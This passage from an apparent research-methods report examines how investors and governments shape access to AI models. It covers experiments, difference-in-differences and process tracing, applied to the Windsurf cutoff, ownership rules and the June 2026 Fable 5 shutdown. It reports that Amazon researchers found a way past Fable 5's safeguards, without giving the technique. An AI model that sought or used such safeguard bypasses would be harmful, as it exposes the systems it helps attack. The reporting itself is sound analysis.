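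Random assignment deals with both errors. If a coin toss decides which applicants the investor supports, those applicants are on average no stronger or weaker than the rest, even in ways nobody measured. Any gap in success that is too large to be chance must then come from the support. The coin toss also makes the investor's position unrelated to what customers or officials want, so an experiment avoids the overlap that keeps a regression on existing records from separating their influence. This is partly why Enns recommends experiments.

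Researchers can rarely assign anything as valuable as a stake in a company at random. But a very close election or the sudden sale of a stake sometimes approximates random assignment, if its timing is unrelated to the applicants.

### Meetings with donors

Studies of campaign contributions have the same difficulty as studies of investors. Donors might get more meetings even if their money made no difference, because people give to legislators who share their views, and legislators like to meet people who share theirs. To address this, Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, randomised whether a congressional office knew about a donation, since they could not randomise who gave.

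They worked with CREDO Action, a liberal organisation with about 3.5 million members, which wanted support for a bill to ban a chemical. The sample was every member of the House of Representatives from one party who had not already cosponsored the bill. They dropped one member after an email went to the wrong office, which left 191. In each district, about a dozen CREDO members who had given to political campaigns agreed to attend a meeting.

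Kalla and Broockman sorted the offices into 64 blocks of three, matching legislators on ideology, environmental voting record and years in Congress, among other things. In each block, one randomly chosen office received an email requesting a meeting with "local campaign donors". The other two received the same email, but with "local constituents" instead. Randomizing within blocks keeps sympathetic legislators from being concentrated in one group by chance.

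CREDO sent the requests in the summer of 2013 and followed up once with offices that didn't reply. Its staff answered questions from a prepared list so that they would treat the two groups the same. Before looking at the results, the researchers ranked by seniority the officials who might attend.

| Most senior person the group met | "Constituents" (127 offices) | "Donors" (64 offices) | Chance of a gap this large if the wording made no difference |
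|---|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% | 7% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% | 0.6% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% | 0.5% |
| Legislative assistant, district director or above | 30.7% | 37.5% | 17% |
| Anyone | 43.3% | 48.4% | 26% |

The last column comes from randomisation inference. Kalla and Broockman assumed that every office would have responded the same way to either email, then repeatedly simulated the draw to see how often chance alone produced a gap as large as the one they observed.

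Offices were only slightly more willing to meet donors, but they sent senior people more than three times as often. That ratio is based on 12 meetings in one group and seven in the other, so the effect is probably real but could be much smaller or larger. An AI study might miss an effect like this if it recorded only approvals and refusals, so it should also record which tier of access each applicant received and how long the developer took to answer.

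The experiment measures the effect of calling people donors, which isn't quite the same as the effect of donating. The email didn't say they had given to the legislator it was sent to, and staff may have assumed that donors knew more about policy or that CREDO cared more about this bill. A meeting also doesn't change a law by itself. Only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, the same share of each group, which is too few to show whether the better meetings helped.

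### An audit of an AI access programme

A similar experiment could test whether a developer favours companies connected to its investors. Suppose a researcher recruits security companies that each have two well-known shareholders, one that also owns part of the developer and one that doesn't. Each company submits a truthful application to the developer's restricted programme. A random draw decides whether the covering letter names the developer's investor, the other shareholder or neither, and everything else follows the same template.

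Naming the second shareholder matters because any famous backer might make a company look more trustworthy. If the developer approves 40% of applications that name nobody, 50% of those that name the unconnected shareholder and 60% of those that name its own investor, only the 10-point difference between the last two groups is evidence of favouritism towards the investor. Comparing the first and last groups would double the apparent effect to 20 points.

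The audit would detect reviewers who favour an investor's affiliates without anyone asking them to, just as people in Gary anticipated what U.S. Steel wanted. It would miss an investor that calls the chief executive. It would also find nothing if reviewers already knew who owned each applicant, which is likely for a company whose investors are public.

Most audit studies use invented applicants, which would be a bad idea here. A researcher would have to forge identity documents and proof of security work to obtain a tool that can attack computer systems, which would probably be illegal. Even a rejected fake application would take reviewers' time and delay real defenders. Using real companies as applicants would avoid the forgery, but if the application form asks for a full list of shareholders, leaving one out would be a lie, so the experiment couldn't go ahead.

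Kalla and Broockman used real donors and real meetings, and CREDO warned its members that it might reveal their donations. The congressional offices didn't know about the experiment. Companies in an AI audit could lose more than CREDO's members, because a refusal could delay their work or count against them later. They would need to understand that risk before agreeing. The developer's reviewers can't give informed consent in advance without learning what the test is about. Senior managers could consent for them and explain afterwards, but managers who know about the test could also warn the reviewers.

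A cooperative developer could run a better test inside its own review process. Two reviewers would assess every application separately, and a random draw would decide which of them saw the investor's name. Suppose they agree on 170 of 200 applications. Of the other 30, the reviewer who saw the name approves 22, and the reviewer who didn't approves the remaining eight. Seeing the name has then added 14 approvals, raising the approval rate by 7 percentage points. If the name made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.6% of the time.

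This design uses no false applications and compares each applicant with itself. However, security vetting makes it hard to hide owners' names completely, because a developer has legitimate reasons to care who controls an applicant. A separate team could check ownership first and remove the names before the main review. The developer would also need to make an ordinary final decision after the test, so that nobody received a dangerous tool through random assignment.

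There may also be too few applicants. Detecting a rise in approvals from 40% to 50% would take almost 400 applications in each of two separate groups, but Project Glasswing had only about 200 members after its June expansion. Few of those would have a suitable investor whom the reviewers didn't already know about. The lowest tier of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program accepts individuals, so its pool of applicants is much larger, but an investor has little reason to care whether one freelance tester gets in. So investors probably have the least influence in the programmes that are easiest to audit.

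### Firms that backed narrow winners

Close elections can replace random assignment when nobody will agree to an experiment. If a candidate wins by a handful of votes, luck could easily have changed the result. Companies that donated to narrow winners should therefore be similar to companies that donated to narrow losers, so researchers can compare how the two groups' value changes after the election.

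*Quid Pro Quo*, by Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch, found that companies did not benefit, on average, when a candidate they had supported won. The study covered more than 2,800 corporations and almost 19,000 races for Congress, governorships and state legislatures between 1980 and 2010, according to the Public Affairs Council's *No PAC Money Quid Pro Quo* (2021). The Council is a trade association with an interest in the result.

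Spenkuch told Kellogg Insight (2017), a Northwestern University publication, why the usual stories about money and politics do not show that donations changed policy. Energy companies gave nearly $1 million to Donald Trump's campaign and later got policies they liked. But Trump had strongly supported the industry from the start of his candidacy, so he might have adopted the same policies without the money. Close elections provide the comparison that these stories lack.

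The finding is good evidence that the average corporate donor doesn't make large profits when its candidate wins. But it covers only contributions from political action committees, the funds through which American companies support candidates, and not lobbying or money that executives give privately. A company that supports both candidates may also have an ally in office whoever wins, and comparing winners with losers won't reveal that benefit.

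Share prices are a blunt measure too. A favour worth $5 million to a company worth $50 billion should raise its value by 0.01%, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary daily movements. *Political Influence and Government Investment* (Brogaard, Denes and Duchin, 2016) also used close elections, but examined government contracts instead. It found that politically connected firms won more and larger contracts, with weaker competition and looser oversight. Both results can be true, because a contract can be a favour and still be too small to noticeably affect the value of a large company.

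*Valuing Changes in Political Networks* (Akey, 2013) is harder to reconcile with the finding of no average benefit. In close special elections, which fill seats vacated between regular elections, firms that had given to winners gained between 1.7% and 6.8% of their value relative to firms that had given to losers. Few other election results arrive on the same day, so the stock market's reaction is easier to attribute to a particular contest. But special elections are rare, so a few unusual contests could strongly affect the estimate. Fowler and colleagues' much larger sample is better evidence about ordinary elections.

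If an investor wanted one customer admitted to a restricted AI programme, that would be even harder to detect in a share price than a government contract, so researchers would have to study the admissions themselves. They would also need a different source of chance variation in ownership, because no close public vote decides whether Amazon owns part of Anthropic.

### Comparing two changes

Difference-in-differences is a method for studying a sudden change that affects one group and not another. Suppose an investor sells its whole stake in a developer. Before the sale, the developer approved 60% of applications from the investor's affiliates and 50% of all others.

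| | Before the sale | After the sale | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor's affiliates | 60% | 40% | −20 points |
| Other applicants | 50% | 45% | −5 points |
| Difference between the groups | 10 points | −5 points | −15 points |

The affiliates' approval rate fell by 20 points, but the developer also became stricter with everyone else. Subtracting the second change from the first gives the estimated effect of the sale:

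(40 − 60) − (45 − 50) = −15 percentage points

The method can be used even if one group is stronger than the other. If affiliates always had better applications, that advantage cancels out because it was present both before and after the sale.

The estimate assumes that without the sale, both groups' rates would have changed by the same amount, so the affiliates' rate would have fallen by 5 points to 55%. Nobody can observe that 55%, but earlier data can make it more or less believable. If the two rates had risen and fallen together for several years, the assumption would look reasonable. If the affiliates' rate had already been falling by 10 points in each period while the other rate fell by 5, the sale would account for only 10 points of the drop.

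The reason for the sale also matters. An investor might sell because it has quarrelled with the developer, and the quarrel could hurt its affiliates whether or not it kept its shares. The investor might also stop sending its best companies to apply, and approvals would then fall because the applications were worse. If the programme has a fixed number of places, every place an affiliate loses goes to somebody else. The estimate would then be twice the affiliates' actual loss if the two groups had equal numbers of applicants.

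Even if a sale were perfectly timed, measuring its effect would take many applications. With 100 in each group before and after the sale, the margin of error on the 15-point estimate is about 19 points either way, so the true effect could be zero. With 400 in each, the margin falls to about 10 points. More applications from the same period would not separate the effect of a single sale from the effects of anything else that happened to the affiliates at the same time.

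### Windsurf loses Claude

A real change of this kind, involving a customer's prospective owner, happened in June 2025. Windsurf, which makes AI coding tools, let users choose among models from several developers, including Anthropic's Claude. In May, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was negotiating to buy Windsurf for up to $3 billion. Anthropic then cut off nearly all the capacity it supplied directly to Windsurf for three Claude 3.x models, with less than a week's notice.

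Windsurf's account is in *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), on the website of Cognition, which later bought the company. Windsurf says it was willing to keep paying and warns that Anthropic's conduct would harm others in the industry. It couldn't get enough capacity from other suppliers, so it stopped offering Claude models directly to free users. Those users could still use Claude through Windsurf with their own Anthropic accounts, so Windsurf lost more than any individual programmer did.

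Anthropic was unusually open about why it cut Windsurf's access to Claude. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, confirmed that OpenAI's reported purchase of Windsurf was the main cause. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," Kaplan said. He also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity, which Anthropic expected new infrastructure from Amazon to relieve.

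Garfinkle (2025), in *OpenAI's $3 billion deal with AI coding startup Windsurf collapses*, reported on 11 July that OpenAI's offer had fallen through and that Google had made a licensing deal with Windsurf instead. Google also hired Windsurf's chief executive and several senior researchers. Three days later Cognition, which makes the AI programmer Devin, announced that it would buy the rest of Windsurf. VentureBeat's *Remaining Windsurf team and tech acquired by Cognition, makers of Devin* quotes Windsurf's interim chief executive saying "we're friends with Anthropic again". By 16 July Windsurf's paying users had direct access to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.

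Access therefore fell when OpenAI looked likely to become the owner and returned within days of another company taking its place. This is stronger evidence than the cut alone, because a rival explanation has to account for both dates. *AI Neutrality* (2026) points out that Anthropic had another incentive to give companies like Windsurf lower priority, since it sells its own coding tool, Claude Code. That may have made the decision easier, but it doesn't explain the timing. Windsurf competed with Claude Code before the reports about OpenAI and continued to do so under Cognition, which also has a rival product, Devin.

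The shortage of computing capacity is a better rival explanation, because new supply could have arrived by July. Kaplan contrasted Windsurf with Cursor, another coding tool, which he described as the kind of lasting partnership Anthropic wanted. Both companies needed scarce capacity and competed with Claude Code, but only Windsurf was about to join OpenAI. The shortage may explain why Anthropic had to limit some customer's access, and the expected purchase explains why it chose Windsurf. This comparison is a difference-in-differences with one company on each side, so it has no useful margin of error, and most of the confidence in the conclusion comes from Kaplan's explanation.

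Larger studies that rely on completion dates can also go wrong, because developers may react before a deal closes. Anthropic reacted to an OpenAI acquisition of Windsurf that never took place, so a researcher who looked for changes in access only after completed acquisitions would have missed the effect entirely. In the invented example, a developer that heard about the sale early might similarly start treating the investor's affiliates differently before the official date, which would make the "before" figures unreliable.

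In TechTalks' *Windsurf navigates AI's model-application war with Devin, renewed Anthropic pact* (2025), Windsurf's head of product said that bringing Claude back was users' top request, although usage had not dropped much while Claude was unavailable.

### The rule on Chinese ownership

Anthropic already refused customers in China, but Chinese companies could reach Claude through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), published on 4 September, formally prohibited this. It excluded any organisation controlled from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer its products, wherever the organisation operates. This included entities more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those countries.

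Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer. It also worried that these companies would use Claude to build military applications or to train competing models through distillation. Compelled cooperation is a national security concern, while distillation is partly a commercial one. Because a single rule addressed both, it is hard to tell how much each mattered.

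CNA's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* cites an Anthropic executive's estimate, given to the Financial Times, that the rule would affect revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". Shareholders who cared only about the next year's sales would have opposed it. But shareholders may also have feared trouble with the US government or wanted to slow down Chinese competitors, and there is no public record of what any of them asked for. The estimate shows that Anthropic didn't simply maximise its immediate revenue, but it doesn't show whether its investors objected, approved or had no say.

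Enforcement lagged behind the announcement. In July 2026, the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic reportedly moves tightens rules after Chinese firms bypass Claude ban* described a Financial Times investigation that found Chinese companies still using Claude through overseas subsidiaries, cloud providers and other workarounds. Anthropic was moving to close these gaps.

Anthropic's revised policy took effect on 12 November 2026. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России*, a Russian newspaper report, says the policy covers companies under the direct or indirect majority control of people from unsupported countries, including when they reach Claude through cloud platforms and resellers. Anthropic presented the revision as a clarification of existing rules. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) found that some individual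 users who had shown Chinese passports lost their accounts after an identity check, while others kept them.

A researcher could use difference-in-differences to measure how many companies the September 2025 rule really excluded. For example, they could compare companies in Singapore that have a Chinese majority owner with similar companies there that have no Chinese owner. If the share using Claude fell from 50% to 30% in the first group and rose from 50% to 55% in the second, the estimated effect would be a drop of 25 percentage points. But usage would be hard to measure because companies that broke the rule would have reason to hide it, which would make the rule look more effective than it was. By 12 November 2026, Anthropic had published no totals for identity checks or closed accounts.

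Another possible comparison is between companies just above and just below the 50% ownership threshold. A company with a 51% Chinese owner may have much in common with one whose Chinese owner has 49%, so a sharp difference in access between them would probably be due to the rule. But owners can adjust their shareholdings. If a parent company sells 2% of its subsidiary to keep access to Claude, the companies just below the threshold will include the ones that wanted access most. The rule also covers control by other means, so some companies below 50% would be denied access too.

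### A customer's owner and a developer's owner

In both cases Anthropic changed a customer's access because of who owned the customer or might soon own it. OpenAI and the Chinese parent companies presumably wanted their businesses to have Claude, so ownership affected the decision, but not in the owners' favor. Neither case is evidence that Amazon, Google or another investor in Anthropic pressed for the result. Anthropic had its own reasons not to supply its main competitor, and would have had them whoever its shareholders were.

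Amazon and Google were investors in Anthropic before, during and after both changes, so difference-in-differences, which needs the supposed cause to change, cannot isolate their influence. Comparing Windsurf in May, June and July therefore reveals a lot about Anthropic's attitude to OpenAI, but not whether Amazon's presence made that attitude stronger. Kaplan's explanation mentions Amazon as a supplier of future computing capacity, and a shortage of Amazon's computers could limit access even if Amazon had no opinion about Windsurf.

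The November 2026 policy comes slightly closer to showing that a developer's ownership affects access. Kommersant reported that Anthropic linked the stricter approach to its coming stock-market listing and wanted to remove customers that broke its regional policy. The prospect of new shareholders and the legal scrutiny they bring may therefore have affected who kept access. This would be influence from investors in general, as there is no sign that any particular investor made a request.

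A better test needs an investor's position to change for reasons unrelated to access. Anthropic's listing on 19 November is a poor candidate because it changed the situation of all the company's shareholders at once, leaving no unaffected investor for comparison. The change that ended Microsoft's exclusive right to host OpenAI's models in April 2026 is also a poor candidate. OpenAI negotiated it to sell through other clouds, so the wish for wider access helped cause the change.

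A forced sale would be more useful. If SoftBank had to sell OpenAI shares to repay the loan it took out against them, a researcher could compare how OpenAI treated SoftBank's affiliates and other applicants before and after the sale. A fall in OpenAI's value might trigger such a sale and also lead OpenAI to loosen its access rules to earn more money. But looser rules would probably help both groups, so the comparison would cancel out most of the effect of the rule change.

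## What do the access disputes of June and July 2026 show?

The most important access decision of 2026 happened only once, so we can't measure private influence on it by comparing averages before and after. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government placed export controls on both models, and Anthropic switched them off for all users worldwide. The day before the order, the chief executive of Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and suppliers, had warned officials about Fable 5. His warning may have caused the order, or officials may have been about to act anyway.

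### How process tracing works

Process tracing tests rival explanations of one event against detailed evidence of how it unfolded. The researcher writes down each explanation, then asks how likely each piece of evidence would be if that explanation were true. Evidence that is equally likely under two explanations doesn't help the researcher choose between them, however striking it is.

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named two kinds of test in a 1997 guide to research methods. An explanation must pass a "hoop test" to remain possible. For example, Amazon's warning could have caused the order only if it came before officials signed it. Passing this test proves little, because many other things also happened before the order. A "smoking gun" test looks for evidence that would be very unlikely if the explanation were false, such as an official's note saying that nothing would happen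 unless Amazon confirmed the problem. Not finding such a note proves little, because officials seldom write them.

Most evidence is weaker than a smoking gun, and a likelihood ratio expresses how much weaker:

Likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if explanation 1 is true) / P(evidence, if explanation 2 is true)

An example with invented numbers shows how the timing of the order could be used as evidence. Suppose the chance of an order within two days of Amazon's warning was 60% if the warning was decisive, and 10% if officials were going to act at some point that month anyway. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. A researcher who initially thought the second explanation twice as likely as the first would multiply odds of 1 to 2 by 6, giving 3 to 1. The probability that the warning was decisive would rise from 33% to 75%.

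The result depends heavily on the 10%. Officials who already distrusted Anthropic might have reacted to the launch of Fable 5 itself, in which case an order within days would be less of a coincidence. If the 10% becomes 30%, the ratio is only 2 and the probability is 50%.

Researchers can multiply the ratios for several pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent once an explanation is assumed. Three newspaper reports that quote the same official count as one piece of evidence. If its ratio is 6, counting it three times would multiply the odds by 216 instead of 6.

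### From release to shutdown and back

Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The rest come from press reports. Times are US Eastern.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About the start of June | Officials threaten Anthropic with export controls over a foreign company's access to Mythos |
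| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on voluntary government vetting of new models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warns officials about Fable 5 |
| 12 June, about 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export-control order |
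| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline worldwide |
| 26 June | The government allows some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for users worldwide |

Amazon's researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) reported in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon told Anthropic promptly, and that Jassy then raised it on a White House call about another subject. Officials encouraged him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon CEO's Talks with U.S. Officials Triggered Crackdown on Anthropic Models*, these conversations prompted the decision. Security researchers began testing Amazon's claims, and Trump later approved the action, although he worried it would hold back innovation.

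The order required a licence before any foreign national could use the models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not cover Americans, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled the models for everybody worldwide. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick when he realised what the order would mean, and Lutnick replied that taking the models offline was the goal.

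### Was Amazon's warning decisive?

The warning was decisive if there would have been no order on 12 June without it. The evidence points in both directions.

| Evidence | If the warning was decisive | If officials would have acted anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Officials had not objected to the planned release | Likely | Surprising |
| Several people involved called Jassy's message the most influential | Likely | Less likely |
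| The order came a day after Jassy's call | Likely | Less likely, unless the launch itself prompted it |
| Officials had threatened export controls about two weeks earlier | Possible | Likely |
| At least five other companies also contacted officials | Possible | Likely |

The first row is the best evidence for Amazon's importance. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to Anthropic as saying that the company had notified the government several times about the release and heard no objection. Anthropic itself said it had explicit approval, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The Commerce Department's own tests had not found serious problems, according to *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a New York Times article in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Officials determined to stop Fable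 5 could have done so much more easily by objecting before 9 June. The Inquirer article is also the source for the second row.

The rival explanation begins with an earlier dispute over Mythos. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get access. Anthropic later told officials about roughly 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Other reports identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. The White House says this was when it first threatened export controls, while a source close to Anthropic says Anthropic ended the Korean firm's access without any such threat.

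The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched. This would be strong evidence that the order was coming anyway, but other accounts are not easy to reconcile with it. The New York Times reported that NSA officials were not involved in the decision on 12 June. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) quoted a White House official who said that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings. All three accounts could be true if the agency lobbied earlier and checked the findings but had no part in the final decision.

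Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* points out the Post's disclosure that its owner, Jeff Bezos, is Amazon's executive chairman. If officials were already set on export controls, Amazon looks less responsible for them. There is no evidence that Bezos's ownership affected the reporting, and Wired separately found that the Korean dispute came first. In the excerpt in Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy*, Wired's sources say Amazon's warning worsened existing worries.

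The administration's longer-running conflict with Anthropic is weaker evidence. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose because it wanted to rule out domestic mass surveillance and control of autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. That history may have made officials quicker to believe the worst about the company, but it had not led them to block Fable 5 before its release. Reuters also reported that the dispute had shown signs of easing (*Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*, The Straits Times).

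The other companies matter more. Axios reported that at least five of them called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, but did not name them. If each had found a problem independently, officials would probably have heard enough to act without Amazon. If they were only repeating Amazon's report, they would have had nothing to say without it. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* supports the first possibility, since it describes Amazon and five other companies finding a workaround while testing the release. But it relies largely on administration officials, who had an interest in showing that the alarm was widespread.

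Anthropic's own response may have been another necessary cause of the order. Amodei spoke to officials three times on 12 June and argued that the bypass was narrow. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. This claim needs some caution because it puts the blame on Anthropic, and people close to the company deny that it refused to fix anything. If the claim is true, Amazon's warning was not enough by itself to cause the order, but it could still have greatly raised the chance of one, which is all that Dahl's measure of influence requires.

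Without Amazon's warning, the government probably would not have issued an order on 12 June. The warning is much less likely to have determined whether the government would restrict models this strong at some point that summer. Officials had already threatened export controls, and one told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration. Researchers who ask only whether Amazon "caused the crackdown" would confuse these two outcomes and could defend either answer.

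Amazon's influence is clearest in the terms on which Fable 5 returned. Anthropic trained a new classifier to stop the technique in Amazon's report, and says it succeeds more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Without the report, Anthropic would have had little reason to build the classifier that month, and it affected users after the export controls ended.

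### What Sacks and Stamos disagreed about

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had recently stepped down as the White House's AI adviser and co-chaired a presidential advisory council, made the administration's case publicly. In the post quoted by the Miami Herald, he wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past Fable 5's guardrails. He said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or remove the model, that "Dario refused", and that the administration had then acted reluctantly. He also denied any link with the Pentagon dispute, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026).

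Sacks's account fits the view that Amazon's report started the process, but it is mostly second-hand. He said he had spoken to many people inside and outside the administration. For months he had also accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulations that favoured it, so he was not a neutral witness to its behaviour.

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, thought the order had no factual basis. He organised an open letter against it that nearly 150 security leaders signed, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models didn't also pose. Katie Moussouris, another security executive, had read the report itself at Anthropic's request and thought it described normal defensive work.

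Anthropic's later tests support them. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found. Amazon's report also included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could produce it. Anthropic chose and ran these tests itself, but some officials told The New York Times much the same thing and called Amazon's report misleading.

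Stamos was arguing about whether the order was justified, not what caused it, and officials can act just as readily on a mistaken warning. But if GPT-5.5 had the same abilities, the contents of Amazon's report can't explain why officials restricted only Anthropic.

Hostility to the company could fill that gap. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* cites a report by The Information that officials were unlikely to extend the controls to other developers. The administration gave a different reason, that Mythos was more capable than anything else on the market. This makes some sense, since a hole in the safeguards matters more when the model is more dangerous. It also fits the government's decision two weeks later to restrict OpenAI's next model, even though Altman was on good enough terms with the administration to sit beside Trump at a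 meeting of G7 leaders in June. Hostility may still explain why Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw a product already in use, whereas OpenAI could negotiate before its launch.

### Security or commerce?

Amazon's motive is a separate question, because a warning can be decisive whatever the reason for it. Amazon has said very little. Its spokesperson said that governments often ask large cloud providers for advice on security risks, and that the company does not discuss the details.

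A source told Cai and Haslett that Amazon was answering a request from the administration for feedback. If so, Amazon did not choose the timing, which makes a commercial plan less likely. In Herrera and Nolan's account, Jassy raised the subject himself during an unrelated call, which is more consistent with such a plan. Both accounts could be true if officials had made a general request earlier, but Nolan found it unclear whether they had asked Amazon to run the tests.

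Three other details favour a security motive. Amazon told Anthropic about the problem first, which it would have been less likely to do if it had hoped to ambush its partner. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's. Amazon also had a lot to lose, because it owned part of Anthropic, sold its models and could expect to profit from Anthropic's coming stock-market listing. The first two details come from people familiar with Amazon or reporting that drew on them, so they deserve less weight than the third, which anyone can check.

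Gizmodo's *Why Would Amazon's CEO Try to Kneecap Anthropic by Tattling to Trump?* describes Amazon's possible commercial motives. Soon after taking more money from Amazon, Anthropic reportedly committed $200 billion to Google's cloud and arranged to rent a data centre from SpaceX. Amazon competes with Google in cloud computing and AI chips, and it was developing its own AI agent to find and fix software flaws. Gizmodo doubted that Amazon expected to get ahead by briefly blocking Anthropic, but suggested that it might have wanted to remind Anthropic who was funding it.

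That would have been an expensive reminder, and no document or witness suggests Amazon intended one. Amazon later worked with Anthropic to review the report. It also joined Anthropic, Google and Microsoft in drafting a common scale for how serious a bypass is. One would expect this cooperation after a security warning that had larger consequences than intended, but a company that had sent a deliberate reminder might do the same.

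The evidence therefore points more to security concerns than to an attempt to damage Anthropic, but it doesn't rule out mixed motives. As a cloud company, Amazon loses money when its customers are attacked, so even a sincere security warning serves its business. Herrera and Nolan also found it unclear whether Jassy expected export controls to follow, although he almost certainly knew that relations between Anthropic and the administration were tense.

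### Twenty customers for GPT-5.6

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to roughly 20 organisations. *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the administration had approved the organisations and that OpenAI had not named any of them. Outsiders therefore could not check whether they had anything in common besides needing the model.

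OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month. It thought it might have to stagger the release but did not expect officials to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) adds that Altman discussed the model with Lutnick two days before the launch. The talks began before the export controls on Anthropic, so some government involvement was likely even without them. But the limits were tighter than OpenAI expected, which suggests that the Fable 5 episode had made officials stricter. Amazon's warning may therefore have also indirectly affected access to a competitor's model.

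OpenAI cooperated but said in its announcement that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and people defending computer systems. Altman did not object to extensive safety testing. "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," he wrote in a post quoted by TechCentral.

It is unclear whether the government wrote the list of partners. OpenAI said it had shared its partners' participation with the government. It may have proposed names and waited for officials to approve or reject them. Even if officials approved every name, OpenAI could have left out companies it expected them to reject, much as people in Gary avoided proposals that U.S. Steel would dislike. To detect that, a researcher would need OpenAI's first draft of the list, written before anyone discussed it with officials.

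The executive order of 2 June asked developers to let officials examine new models for up to 30 days but gave the government no formal role in approving releases. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called its arrangement voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But OpenAI agreed to it two weeks after its main competitor had lost its best products in an afternoon, and a request backed by such a recent example can work much like an order. One person familiar with the export controls had already told Axios that they amounted to a licensing regime in practice, because companies would not dare to defy the White House.

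Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained that political appointees were deciding "company by company" who got the newest models, with no law, process or oversight governing their choices (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). The administration had also let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited set of American organisations that day, so her criticism applied to Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

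The arrangement for GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days. At the start of July, OpenAI was still in daily technical discussions with the government about a wider release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration then cleared the model, and OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July. Axios described the government and the developers as negotiating access case by case.

### What became of government selection

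Both developers wanted written rules to replace these negotiations. On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and to tell them promptly about any serious bypass of those safeguards. It was still in talks with the government about when the remaining domestic and foreign Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5.

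On 29 September, the White House and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI). Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed under the accord to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These measures address how the companies manage their own risks and do not require officials to approve individual customers.

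The government's role in choosing users has narrowed since June, but officials still help review applications to the top tier of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. This arrangement is more predictable than intervention by a letter from the Commerce Department.

### Coding influence that runs through a government order

The shutdown could enter a dataset in several ways, and they give opposite answers about Amazon.

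| What the researcher records | What the case appears to show |
|---|---|
| Who switched off the models | Anthropic decided, and Amazon had no role |
| Who issued the order | The government decided, and Amazon had no role |
| What Amazon's financial interests imply it wanted | Amazon wanted the models on sale and lost |
| What Amazon did beforehand | Amazon warned officials, and the restriction followed |

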